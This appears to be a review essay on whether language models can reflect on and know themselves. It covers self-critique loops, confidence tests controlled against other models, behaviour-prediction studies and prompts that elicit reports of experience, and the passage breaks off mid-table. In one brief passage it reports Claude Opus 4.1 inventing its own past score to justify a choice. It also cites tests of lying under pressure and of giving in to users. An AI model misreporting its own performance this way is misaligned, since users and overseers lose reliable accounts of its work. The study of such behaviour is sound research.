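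In each of 64 sessions, a model had to produce four items without copying any from published tests. In half the sessions it invented them, and in the other half it looked for existing trick questions outside those tests. Only 59 of the 256 items were valid. The model was then told which items had failed, explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again with that advice in the prompt.

The share of valid items rose from 23 to 44 percent, but only failed items were retried, so the share could not fall. If second attempts had been no better than first ones, it would still have reached about 41 percent, because 1 − 0.77² = 0.41. The same calculation gives 31 percent for items the models invented, which reached 28 percent, and 49 percent for items they looked for, which reached 60 percent. The estimate is rough because the failed items came disproportionately from harder sessions, but it suggests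 that most of the overall gain came from simply trying again.

A direct comparison suggests the same conclusion. The researchers compared three kinds of advice (an explanation, step-by-step instructions and keywords) with a plain request to replace the failed items. The plain request worked about as well as the instructions or the keywords.

Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4 percent broke the same rule as before. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, 74.7 percent would have matched even if the second failures had been drawn at random from the observed mix. The models therefore repeated their failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts.

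One case shows that the written reasoning can do little to constrain the answer. o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that it wasn't part of the Cognitive Reflection Test. On the second attempt, the model justified the same choice and produced the riddle again.

### What happens with more rounds

Ten rounds of criticism are still second-order reflection if each one is about the latest answer. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In each round, the model saw its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it.

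The average change in the text fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, on a scale where 0 means identical text. The drop was 84 percent for Claude, 59 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 37 percent for Gemini. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In some sequences, DeVilling added one outside check at round three, such as a single calculation. The text then changed 28 percent more in the next round than it had just before the check.

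DeVilling concludes that models without new information mostly restate what they have already written. The accuracy figures support this, but the shrinking changes alone do not, because a model with a right answer ought to stop changing it. DeVilling also instructed the models not to add new information except at the outside check, which would encourage restatement whatever their abilities. The three models tested are all small and older.

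*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the benefits of self-refinement level off after a few rounds, and that revising without outside feedback can lower accuracy.

Yu and colleagues gave deepseek-v4-flash 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and varied the maximum number of replies per question from one, which allowed no reflection, to four. Accuracy was 74 percent with a maximum of one, two or three, and 73 percent with four.

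The test hardly ever reached the deeper rounds, because the model could stop early by writing "CONFIRMED" and usually did so at the first opportunity. Even when allowed four replies per question, it wrote an average of only 2.06, so these results don't prove that deeper reflection is useless. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure is also uncertain by about 9 points either way. In another session, the same model got 81 percent of the same questions right in a single attempt.

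A larger run with 500 questions shows what the first critique achieved:

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote "CONFIRMED" | 68% | 16% |
| Model proposed a change | 6% | 10% |

Yu and colleagues report that the model judged its answer correctly in 78 percent of cases. It would have scored 74 percent by confirming every answer. If we count "CONFIRMED" as high confidence, the type-2 hit rate is 0.92 and the false-alarm rate is 0.62, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. The model therefore had some ability to spot its mistakes, but it confirmed about six in ten of them.

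The same loop helped on other tasks. With 500 questions per task and up to three replies, accuracy rose from 93.6 to 97.8 percent on school arithmetic and from 26.2 to 40.4 percent on competition mathematics. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, improved from 31.6 to 43.2 percent on the competition problems and hardly changed on Big-Bench Hard. The starting scores in competition mathematics are surprisingly low for these models, so some of the gain may come from second replies that were easier for the marking program to read.

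### Revising alone and after seeing other opinions

A model may revise its answer because it has found a flaw or because others disagree. *MEDLEY-BENCH* is designed to separate these two reasons. Abtahi and colleagues gave 35 models 130 cases in medicine, software and statistics, 100 of which have no single right answer. For each case, a model first takes a position on five claims and states its confidence in each one.

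The model then revises this response in private, guided by three questions: which claim it is least confident about, what the strongest argument is against the claim it is most confident about, and whether it has contradicted itself. In a separate conversation, it revises its original response after reading what eight other models wrote and a summary of the majority view. The difference between the two revisions is meant to measure social influence, but it may also reflect the three questions, which only the private revision uses.

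Those questions themselves greatly increased the number of revisions. When the researchers only asked five models to review their analysis, the models revised 37 percent of their claims on average. With the three questions, they revised 96 percent. Counting revisions is a poor way to measure reflection, because models will report faults when a prompt asks for them, and a model that revises nearly everything has not picked out its weak claims.

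In a follow-up with 11 models, the researchers reversed the majority figures but left the other models' arguments unchanged. Mistral Small 3.1's score moved by 11.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 0.2, which suggests that Mistral had relied on the majority figures and Claude on the arguments.

In the ordinary test, graders rated whether each model's prose cited specific arguments or the size of the majority. Models that cited arguments tended to move less when the figures changed (rank correlation −0.82). This is a rare case of a grade for written reflection agreeing with the models' behavior, though the sample was only 11 models and none of the other nine graded qualities predicted the result.

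### Prompts that lead models to describe experience

Some reflection prompts concern a model's present state rather than its answers. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to focus on focus itself and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. For comparison, they asked the same question after a prompt to write about Roman history, after a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and with no earlier prompt. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition, and a grader model classified each reply by whether it reported an experience.

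After the self-referential prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported experience in 66 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96 percent and the other five models in all of them. In the comparison conditions, six of the seven models almost never reported experience. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported it in 82 percent of trials after the history prompt, 22 percent after the consciousness prompt and 100 percent with no earlier prompt.

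The grader counted all 50 of Claude 4 Opus's trials in the condition with no earlier prompt as reports of experience. Yet the sample replies printed for that condition are uncertain, and in one the model could not identify any clear experience. Either the samples are unrepresentative or the grader counted uncertain replies as affirmations.

The experiment shows that a few sentences can move a model's self-description from one extreme to the other, but it doesn't show which part of them is responsible. Unlike the comparison prompts, the self-referential prompt also instructed models to keep their focus on "the present state", which may have encouraged them to describe such a state.

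Berg and colleagues argue that the reports are more than role-play. In Llama 3.3 70B, they altered internal features associated with deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 percent when they amplified them. Suppression also produced more truthful answers to factual questions than amplification did. They infer that the model's denials of consciousness may be the role-play. But they accept that a model could reproduce human descriptions of experience without representing this as a performance, in which case suppressing role-play features would not stop it. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

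Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models directly whether they were sentient, and the models consistently denied it. They found no clear sign in the models' internal activity that the denials were untruthful. Kaiser and Enderby did not use the self-referential prompt, so their result doesn't contradict Berg's.

A model's answer about whether it is conscious is not good evidence if the model was trained to give it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such answers through the training of small open models. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text they first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that came later. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. Models can also copy descriptions of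 inner life and expressions of doubt from human writing, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gaming problem.

### What prose can show that a number cannot

If a model reports 60 percent confidence in a long calculation, the user learns that something may be wrong, but not where. A specific criticism, such as "Step 12 divides by the wrong total", lets the user find the step and check it without trusting the model, even if they don't know the right answer.

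Some evidence suggests that naming the error helps models too. When Yu and colleagues had deepseek-v4-flash answer each competition problem three times and took the most common answer, it got 35.6 percent right. The critique loop reached 40.4 percent with fewer replies. Unlike a vote, a critique can lead to an answer the model has not already given. Weatherhead and colleagues found that explaining the failure was the only kind of advice that beat a plain second attempt on average, by roughly one valid item per session, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models.

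### Turning a reflection into checkable claims

The tester can ask for specific errors instead of asking the model to reflect:

> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
>
> You gave this answer earlier: 1493
>
> If this answer contains a mistake, name it in one sentence that someone could check without asking you. If you find no mistake, reply NONE.
>
> Mistake: [one sentence or NONE]

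Without the option to reply "NONE", the prompt would presuppose a mistake. The following rules apply to replies to this prompt and to longer reflections already collected.

1. Split the text into single claims and write down what would show each one to be false. Set aside claims such as "I confused the two events" unless there is some outside measure of what happened in the model.
2. Show a grader each reflection with four answers to different questions, after removing any names and dates that give the match away. If graders pick the right answer only about a quarter of the time, the reflections say nothing specific about the answers.
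3. Have graders check each claim on its own, without the surrounding prose or the model's name. This reduces the effect of length and style.
4. Include right answers as well as wrong ones. Report how often the model named the real mistake in a wrong answer, and how often it found a mistake in a right one. A model that criticises everything will do well on the first count and badly on the second.
5. If the model revises its answer, compare the result with a plain second attempt that uses the same number of replies.
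6. Ask the question again after an unrelated prompt. If the model's claims change, report both versions.

To grade a reflection on a reflection, the tester shows the model one criticism it made and asks whether that criticism was sound. For example, a criticism that called 1493 wrong because it is the year of the papal ruling was sound, but one that called 1494 wrong was not. The tester needs both sound and unsound criticisms, because otherwise a model that approves every criticism would get a perfect score. As with verdicts on confidence, the model should judge the same answers again without seeing the criticism.

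## Checking that a model knows itself and not only which questions are hard

A model can give good confidence ratings without using any information about itself. Almost any model can name the capital of France, but many would get the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas wrong. If a model gives high confidence on the first question and low confidence on the second, its ratings may only reflect that treaty dates are harder than capitals for models in general.

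Knowing only which questions are hard can produce a high score. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones. A program with no information about the model reports high confidence for every easy question and low confidence for every hard one. Its type-2 hit rate is 90 ÷ 130 = 0.69 and its false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 70 = 0.14, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. In the invented example used for scoring, Model A reached only 0.70 by judging its own answers.

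Ratings like these still help a user decide which answers to check. But they can't help the user choose between Claude and Gemini for a particular question, because both models would be confident about the same questions. They also aren't evidence that a model monitors itself. To test that, a tester needs to know how well an outsider could have predicted which answers would be right.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

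Psychologists first encountered this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared articles of clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost article four times as often as the leftmost, but said they chose it for the quality of its fabric and denied that position had mattered.

In another experiment, people studied lists of words, some of which changed their answers to later questions. Nisbett and Wilson asked the participants which words had influenced them, and asked outsiders to guess. The outsiders' guesses did not correlate with the words' real effects but closely matched the participants' own reports. The participants had apparently relied on the same common-sense theories as the outsiders. Both groups did badly, so a tester who repeats this comparison should report both scores, not only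 the gap between them.

For a language model, the outsider is usually another model, which is given the same questions and predicts which ones the original model will get right. This comparison has to run in both directions, because a stronger model may be better at predicting any model's correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen was better at predicting both models, so a comparison on Qwen's answers alone would have made it look as if Qwen had special knowledge of itself.

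A simpler outside predictor is a statistical formula that uses only surface features of the question, such as its length, reading level and whether it contains mathematical notation. The Delegate Game, which the next section describes, has controls of this kind. If the formula predicts whether the model will answer correctly as well as the model's own confidence does, there is no reason to credit the model with self-knowledge. If the formula does worse, the model may still be judging general difficulty, because surface features miss some of what makes a question hard, such as the obscurity of a treaty it asks about.

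The tester can also set aside the questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, since a sense of general difficulty is enough to predict those results. On contested questions, where some models succeed and others fail, a model needs to know something about its own strengths to predict how it will do. However, removing the easiest and hardest questions tends to weaken any correlation between confidence and accuracy, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than in the general population. A lower score on contested questions therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks self-knowledge, and the tester has to compare it with the outsider's score on the same questions.

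### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting applied several of these controls to 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six question sets, each with 421 to 1,000 questions, covering general knowledge, university subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. They asked each model once per question for a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as a relevant passage or a worked solution. They then checked whether it could.

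The researchers first looked for a sense of difficulty shared across models. If two models rank questions alike but one says yes more readily, that model will be the one saying yes in nearly all their disagreements. After adjusting for this difference in readiness, a single shared scale explained 55 percent of the variation in confidence on general knowledge and 48 percent on university subjects. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the legal questions, where the two largest factors explained 36 and 31 percent. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

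A shared scale leaves room for small but accurate differences between models, so Moran and Whiting also compared the models two at a time. Suppose Claude says it can date the treaty and Gemini says it can't. If Claude then gets the date right and Gemini gets it wrong, their difference in confidence was informative. The researchers summarised such differences over all the questions with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 if the difference in confidence has no relation to the difference in performance. Ordinary covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together, makes the logic visible:

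> Covariance of the differences = (A's confidence with A's accuracy) + (B's confidence with B's accuracy) − (A's confidence with B's accuracy) − (B's confidence with A's accuracy)

If each model's confidence predicts the other model's accuracy as well as its own, the terms cancel and the result is 0.

The average tau was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MathBench, the other set of competition problems. These values are too large to be due to chance, but tau can rise even when a model's confidence doesn't depend on the question. For example, a weak model that answers no to every question will be less confident and less accurate than a strong one. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, tau fell to about zero on every set except MathBench.

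They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its result. This did not change any model's calibration, but paired models no longer found the same questions hard. Tau was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, again except on MathBench. So the models' judgements carried information about accuracy, but nearly all of it applied to every model rather than specifically to the one making the judgement.

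Even the models' shared sense of difficulty predicted performance poorly on contested questions, where between 10 and 90 percent of models were right and between 10 and 90 percent were confident. Across all the general-knowledge questions, the models' common confidence scale had a correlation of 0.59 with their common performance scale, but on the contested ones the correlation was 0.23. On olympiad mathematics, the same restriction lowered it from 0.43 to 0.08. Part of the drop was expected because removing the extremes lowers a correlation.

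Finally, the researchers took a typical model for each set, asked it for the same judgement 20 times, and used its share of yes replies as its confidence. The table compares this confidence with three outside predictors: the average of all the models' single replies, a formula based on surface features of the question, and a formula that also uses features of the model's reasoning, such as how often "maybe" and "wait" appear. The scores are AUROCs for predicting whether the typical model would be right.

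| Questions | Model | Own share of yes replies | All models' average | Question features | Question and reasoning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| University subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Legal contracts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
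| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The formula that used only the question clearly beat the model on legal contracts and nowhere else, so simple features such as word count don't explain most of these judgements. The average of all the models did at least as well as the model itself in every row. This fits with models judging which questions are hard for all of them, but it doesn't rule out some knowledge specific to each model, because averaging 20 opinions also removes random error. A better test would be whether a model's own confidence improves a prediction that already uses the average.

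### Why mathematics looked different

On MathBench, the more confident model tended to do better, even when the two models were equally accurate overall. But the effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning, where the median tau was 0.129. When both models or neither had this training, the effect was not statistically significant.

Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. The prompt made this easy because it requested a brief explanation before the verdict. To detect such replies, the researchers looked for at least three of five signs: words for calculation, mathematical notation, numbered steps, phrases such as "we get", and a length of more than 120 words.

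Letting a model try a problem before it forecasts whether it can solve it may suit a user who wants a forecast, since trying is an excellent way to find out. But the forecast then doesn't show whether the model can sense its abilities without using them. It also gives reasoning models an unfair advantage over models that answer immediately.

### What a single yes or no could have missed

The near-zero result applies only to yes-or-no judgements, which hide differences in confidence. A model that would have put its chances at 60 percent and one that would have put them at 95 probably both said yes. The models also replied only once in the main comparison, with randomness turned off, so a nearly even judgement looked as firm as any other.

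The timing of the self-assessments may matter more. The models assessed themselves either before answering or after answering correctly with help, when the researchers asked whether they could have done so without the help. They never rated a particular answer, such as "1493". A model might be unable to judge whether it dates treaties better than other models but still be able to detect that a date it has just given is doubtful.

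A model can also contain information that doesn't reach its reply. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from internal activity whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the activity of the model that would answer, and others used the activity of a different model that had read the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

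On full sets of questions, the outside probes mostly predicted as well as probes of the model's own activity. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so an outside probe could succeed by detecting whether the model it read knew the answer. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activity gave the better prediction on these questions in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but it gave no advantage in mathematics.

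The advantage is real but tiny. In a rerun that included a larger model, the best outside probe for Gemma had an AUROC of about 0.50 on contested trivia questions, and Gemma's own probe had about 0.53. Selecting contested questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that its own model knows the answer now leads to the wrong prediction about Gemma. That could exaggerate the gap, although such signs would also be information specific to one model. A more sensitive test than yes or no might therefore find a little individual self-knowledge about facts, but these results give no reason to expect much.

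### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Asking a model whether its answers are correct is an awkward way to test self-knowledge, because anyone who knows the right answers can judge that too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) instead asked models about their own behaviour. They typically quoted a prompt and asked what the second character of the model's reply would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt to check.

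Before training on this task, the models did little better than guessing the most common reply. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on records of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same records. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.4 percent and Llama's was 36.6 percent. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent with more training.

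They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour only 21.7 percent. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a description of itself.

The ability was limited. Models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model runs through its next few words internally and then works out the property it was asked about, which would work for the start of a reply but not for anything long. They also point out that in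 2022 Kadavath and co-workers compared models' predictions of their own and each other's correctness, with mixed but generally positive results.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without any training. In the four tasks of their test, Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word in its reply, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will take after reasoning, identifies which of five wordings of a question produced a reply, and writes clues that a fresh copy of itself uses to guess a secret word. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

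The tasks gave different results, though. The published scores cover ten models, with a separate average for self-prediction. The ten models' scores appear to show how well each predicted its peers. If so, self-prediction scored higher than peer prediction on the words (55 against 52 percent) and the dilemmas (69 against 62), but lower on the wordings (39 against 43) and the clues (94 against 95). The evidence for self-knowledge would then come mainly from the two tasks that involve forecasting.

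### When better predictions are not about the self

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a broader benchmark with nine kinds of question, such as whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer. They subtract the score of a dummy predictor that knows only how often each outcome occurs:

> Skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

A model that changes its answer in only 5 percent of cases can score 0.95 by always predicting that it won't change, but its skill is 0.

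Even leading models sometimes failed to predict their own answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school arithmetic problem correctly, with the answer 623. Both predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but with the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini did so in all ten.

Training raised the average skill of three smaller open models. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the models had learned about themselves by asking the trained models to predict one another. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Self-prediction had an advantage between Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B on one task, but there was no consistent pattern. A rise in skill could therefore reflect a better understanding of how language models behave in general.

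Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested that possibility by changing whom the question was about. They used 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and nine existing tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who objects. For each test, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions, then asked for a prediction of each rate. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

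| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' average predictions about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

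Averaging cancels out random error, which gives the two averages an advantage, so the fairest test compares one model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The one clear effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points when the models had only a description.

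Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether a model's predictions about itself helped predict its behaviour beyond what the other models' measured behaviour could. Predictions made from a description added nothing detectable. Those made after seeing the items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Some of this may be self-knowledge, but it could equally come from reading the items well, because an outsider could notice things about an item that the other models' average behaviour does not capture.

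*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a clearer advantage for a model's own explanations. It measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helped other models predict that model's behaviour, then swapped in explanations by models from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other explainer was a stronger model. They evidently contain something specific to the model, but this need not come from self-observation. The same system produces the answer and the explanation, so both can show its habits of reasoning.

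### Do models know their favourite animal?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used questions that have no right answer, so that a model can't predict its reply by knowing the facts. For his blog post *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), he asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, each ten times, always in a new conversation. They chose the octopus 37 times out of 40.

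He then started 12 new conversations by asking the models for their second-favourite animal. They chose the octopus in 11 of them. When he then asked for their favourite, the most common choice was a crow, a raven or the crow family. In the ten conversations where a model had named the octopus as its second favourite and another animal as its favourite, he asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite at the start. Every model said no or probably not. He also asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite. ChatGPT and Grok said never or almost never, and no estimate was higher than 30 percent.

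Anyone who had read the first 40 conversations would have predicted far better. But the models made their predictions after ranking the octopus second, and may have answered to be consistent with that ranking. Asking for the prediction in a new conversation would distinguish poor self-knowledge from consistency with an earlier reply.

Schwitzgebel considers another defence, that "you" may refer only to the conversation, so that asking for the second-favourite animal creates a speaker who really does prefer crows. He replies that an accurate model would then have said that a different opening question would have created a different speaker, who likes octopuses best, and none of the models said so. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by specifying what the prediction is about, for example "the reply this model would give in a new conversation that begins with this question".

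### Is privileged access enough?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example that people can tell they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models, saying that a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper tests this on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model can estimate its temperature from how erratic its text looks, but so can any other reader, and the models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

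Singh and colleagues accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it is not sufficient. Their argument has four steps:

1. Introspection is about a system's inner states, so a report that anyone could derive from the prompt is not evidence of it.
2. Everything a language model does is a computation over its internal activity. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it uses that activity, but nobody would call this introspection.
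3. A model could therefore report something that only its internal activity reveals, using the same kind of processing that it uses for film reviews.
4. Introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process that takes a representation of the system's own computation as its input. Replies alone can't establish that such a process exists, so researchers also have to examine the mechanism.

Singh and colleagues re-examine two kinds of experiment. One comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), which inserted representations of known concepts into models' activity and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them. Singh and colleagues object that a model could notice an insertion from a general sense that something was odd. They asked open models to choose between three explanations: a change to their activity, a manipulative prompt,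 or nothing unusual. Llama 3.1 70B had detected insertions when the only alternative was no change, but it performed close to chance with all three options.

One can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth as too demanding. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" conception in which a self-report counts as introspective if it gives insight into the model's workings and depends on the model's internal activity at the time. Some philosophers also hold that people know their own minds largely by inference, so a standard requiring a separate inner monitor might exclude much human self-knowledge.

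The lightweight conception alone is too weak here, because a model could satisfy it by guessing its temperature from its own text. It is a good reply when combined with the comparison that Song and colleagues require. If a model's confidence identifies errors that no outsider could identify with as little computation, users have a reason to ask for it, whether or not a separate monitor produced it. But Singh and colleagues are right that this would not show how the model identified the errors. Researchers who find an advantage over outsiders can claim privileged access, but they need evidence about the mechanism before they claim an inner monitor.

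### The smallest useful set of controls

A study that claims self-knowledge on the basis of confidence ratings should include at least these four controls:

1. **The record of other models.** Use the share of other models that got each question right to predict the tested model's errors, together with simple features of the question. Then add the model's confidence and see whether the prediction improves on questions that played no part in fitting it.
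2. **Another model as observer, in both directions.** Choose two models of similar ability and have each predict its own correctness and the other's from the same information. If one receives training or examples, the other needs the same. In a third-order test, the observer also sees the confidence rating it has to judge.
3. **A separate score for contested questions.** Two models may agree on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a test with 2,000 questions leaves only about 400 on which one is right and the other wrong. The observer's score on those questions belongs beside the model's own.
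4. **No solving in the confidence prompt.** Turn reasoning off if possible, allow only a rating as the reply, and report the length of any reasoning that remains. If the model can't respond without reasoning, give the observer the same chance to work on the question.

The first of these takes almost no extra work when a study already covers several models, because it needs no new prompts and the study has already marked every model's answers.

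## Tests that use the model's choices and internal states

A model can give a plausible confidence rating without drawing on self-knowledge. A tester can therefore ignore what the model writes about itself and observe what it does when the best choice depends on whether it knows the answer.

Animals can't describe their thoughts, so researchers have to study those thoughts through the animals' choices. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two kinds of animal test. In one, the animal gets perception or memory problems of varying difficulty and can decline any it is unsure about. In the other, it has to prepare for a future need, for example by choosing a tool or hiding food, which may require it to forecast its own behaviour.

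Choices can mislead too. An animal that declines the problems it would have failed may be monitoring its memory, or it may have learned that blurry pictures rarely lead to a reward. Similarly, a language model may decline questions just because they look hard, so tests based on choices need the same controls as tests based on ratings.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman turned the first kind of animal test into a game for language models:

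1. In a baseline test, the model answers every question, with no mention of a game. Ackerman records whether each answer is right and, if the provider reveals it, the probability the model gave to each option.
2. The game prompt shows 50 other questions from the same set, along with the model's own answers and whether a simulated teammate got each one right.
3. The prompt then presents a new question. The model can answer it or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.
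4. Ackerman compares these decisions with the baseline results. A model that monitors itself should pass on more of the questions it got wrong.

He ran the game on 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The questions came from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. On average, models got 48 percent right on multiple choice and 23 percent on short answers, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

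Ackerman used partial correlation to separate self-monitoring from a sense of which questions look hard. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains after removing what other variables can explain. These variables included the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and human difficulty ratings for the science questions. For some models, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

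The highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, so correctness accounted for at most about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation that the controls left unexplained. Many models showed some effect, but few showed it on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a harsh standard here. If a model is mistaken but very sure that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1493, answering is a sensible use of its confidence, yet it lowers the correlation. Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with entropy, a measure of how widely the model's baseline probabilities were spread over the options:

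> Entropy = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

With four options, entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one and 2 if it gives each 25 percent. The partial correlation between entropy and the decisions reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Decisions therefore followed the model's uncertainty more closely than its errors. This analysis covers only multiple-choice questions and models whose providers reveal probabilities.

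Several habits hurt the models' performance. Some hardly ever passed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had got everything right so far, and OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer themselves. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

A model can match the score of the better of the two players without monitoring itself, by always answering or always passing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose choices raised the team's score above the better player's on any question set, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 points on SimpleQA. Most of the other results were well below the better player's score.

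Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. These ratings mostly followed the questions' surface features more closely, and entropy less closely, than the decisions in the game did, which supports using choices. Written explanations were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its score on the 50 earlier questions, giving 22 percent in one reply and 64 percent in another, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

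One objection is that possible answers compete with the option to pass when the model produces its reply, so uncertainty could affect the choice without the model monitoring that uncertainty. In a version of the test where the models first decided only whether to answer, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that models largely share a sense of difficulty, and the controls may not remove all of it. Adding other models' results as a control would show how much of the 0.3 is specific to the model making the choice.

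### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. In a new conversation, the model sees a question from the baseline test with its previous answer blanked out. The prompt states that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. For example, a model that would have answered 1493 has to recognise this and choose another year.

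Answers can also change by chance. For comparison, Ackerman used a neutral prompt, which states that the response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again:

> Normalised lift = (change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) ÷ (100% − change rate with the neutral prompt)

If a model changes 10 percent of its answers with the neutral prompt and 40 percent in the game, its lift is 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1, but even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. On multiple-choice questions, picking one of the four options at random would have changed 75 percent of the answers, and every model changed well under that share.

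A model could still raise its change rate without predicting its earlier answer, so Ackerman tested three other explanations:

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
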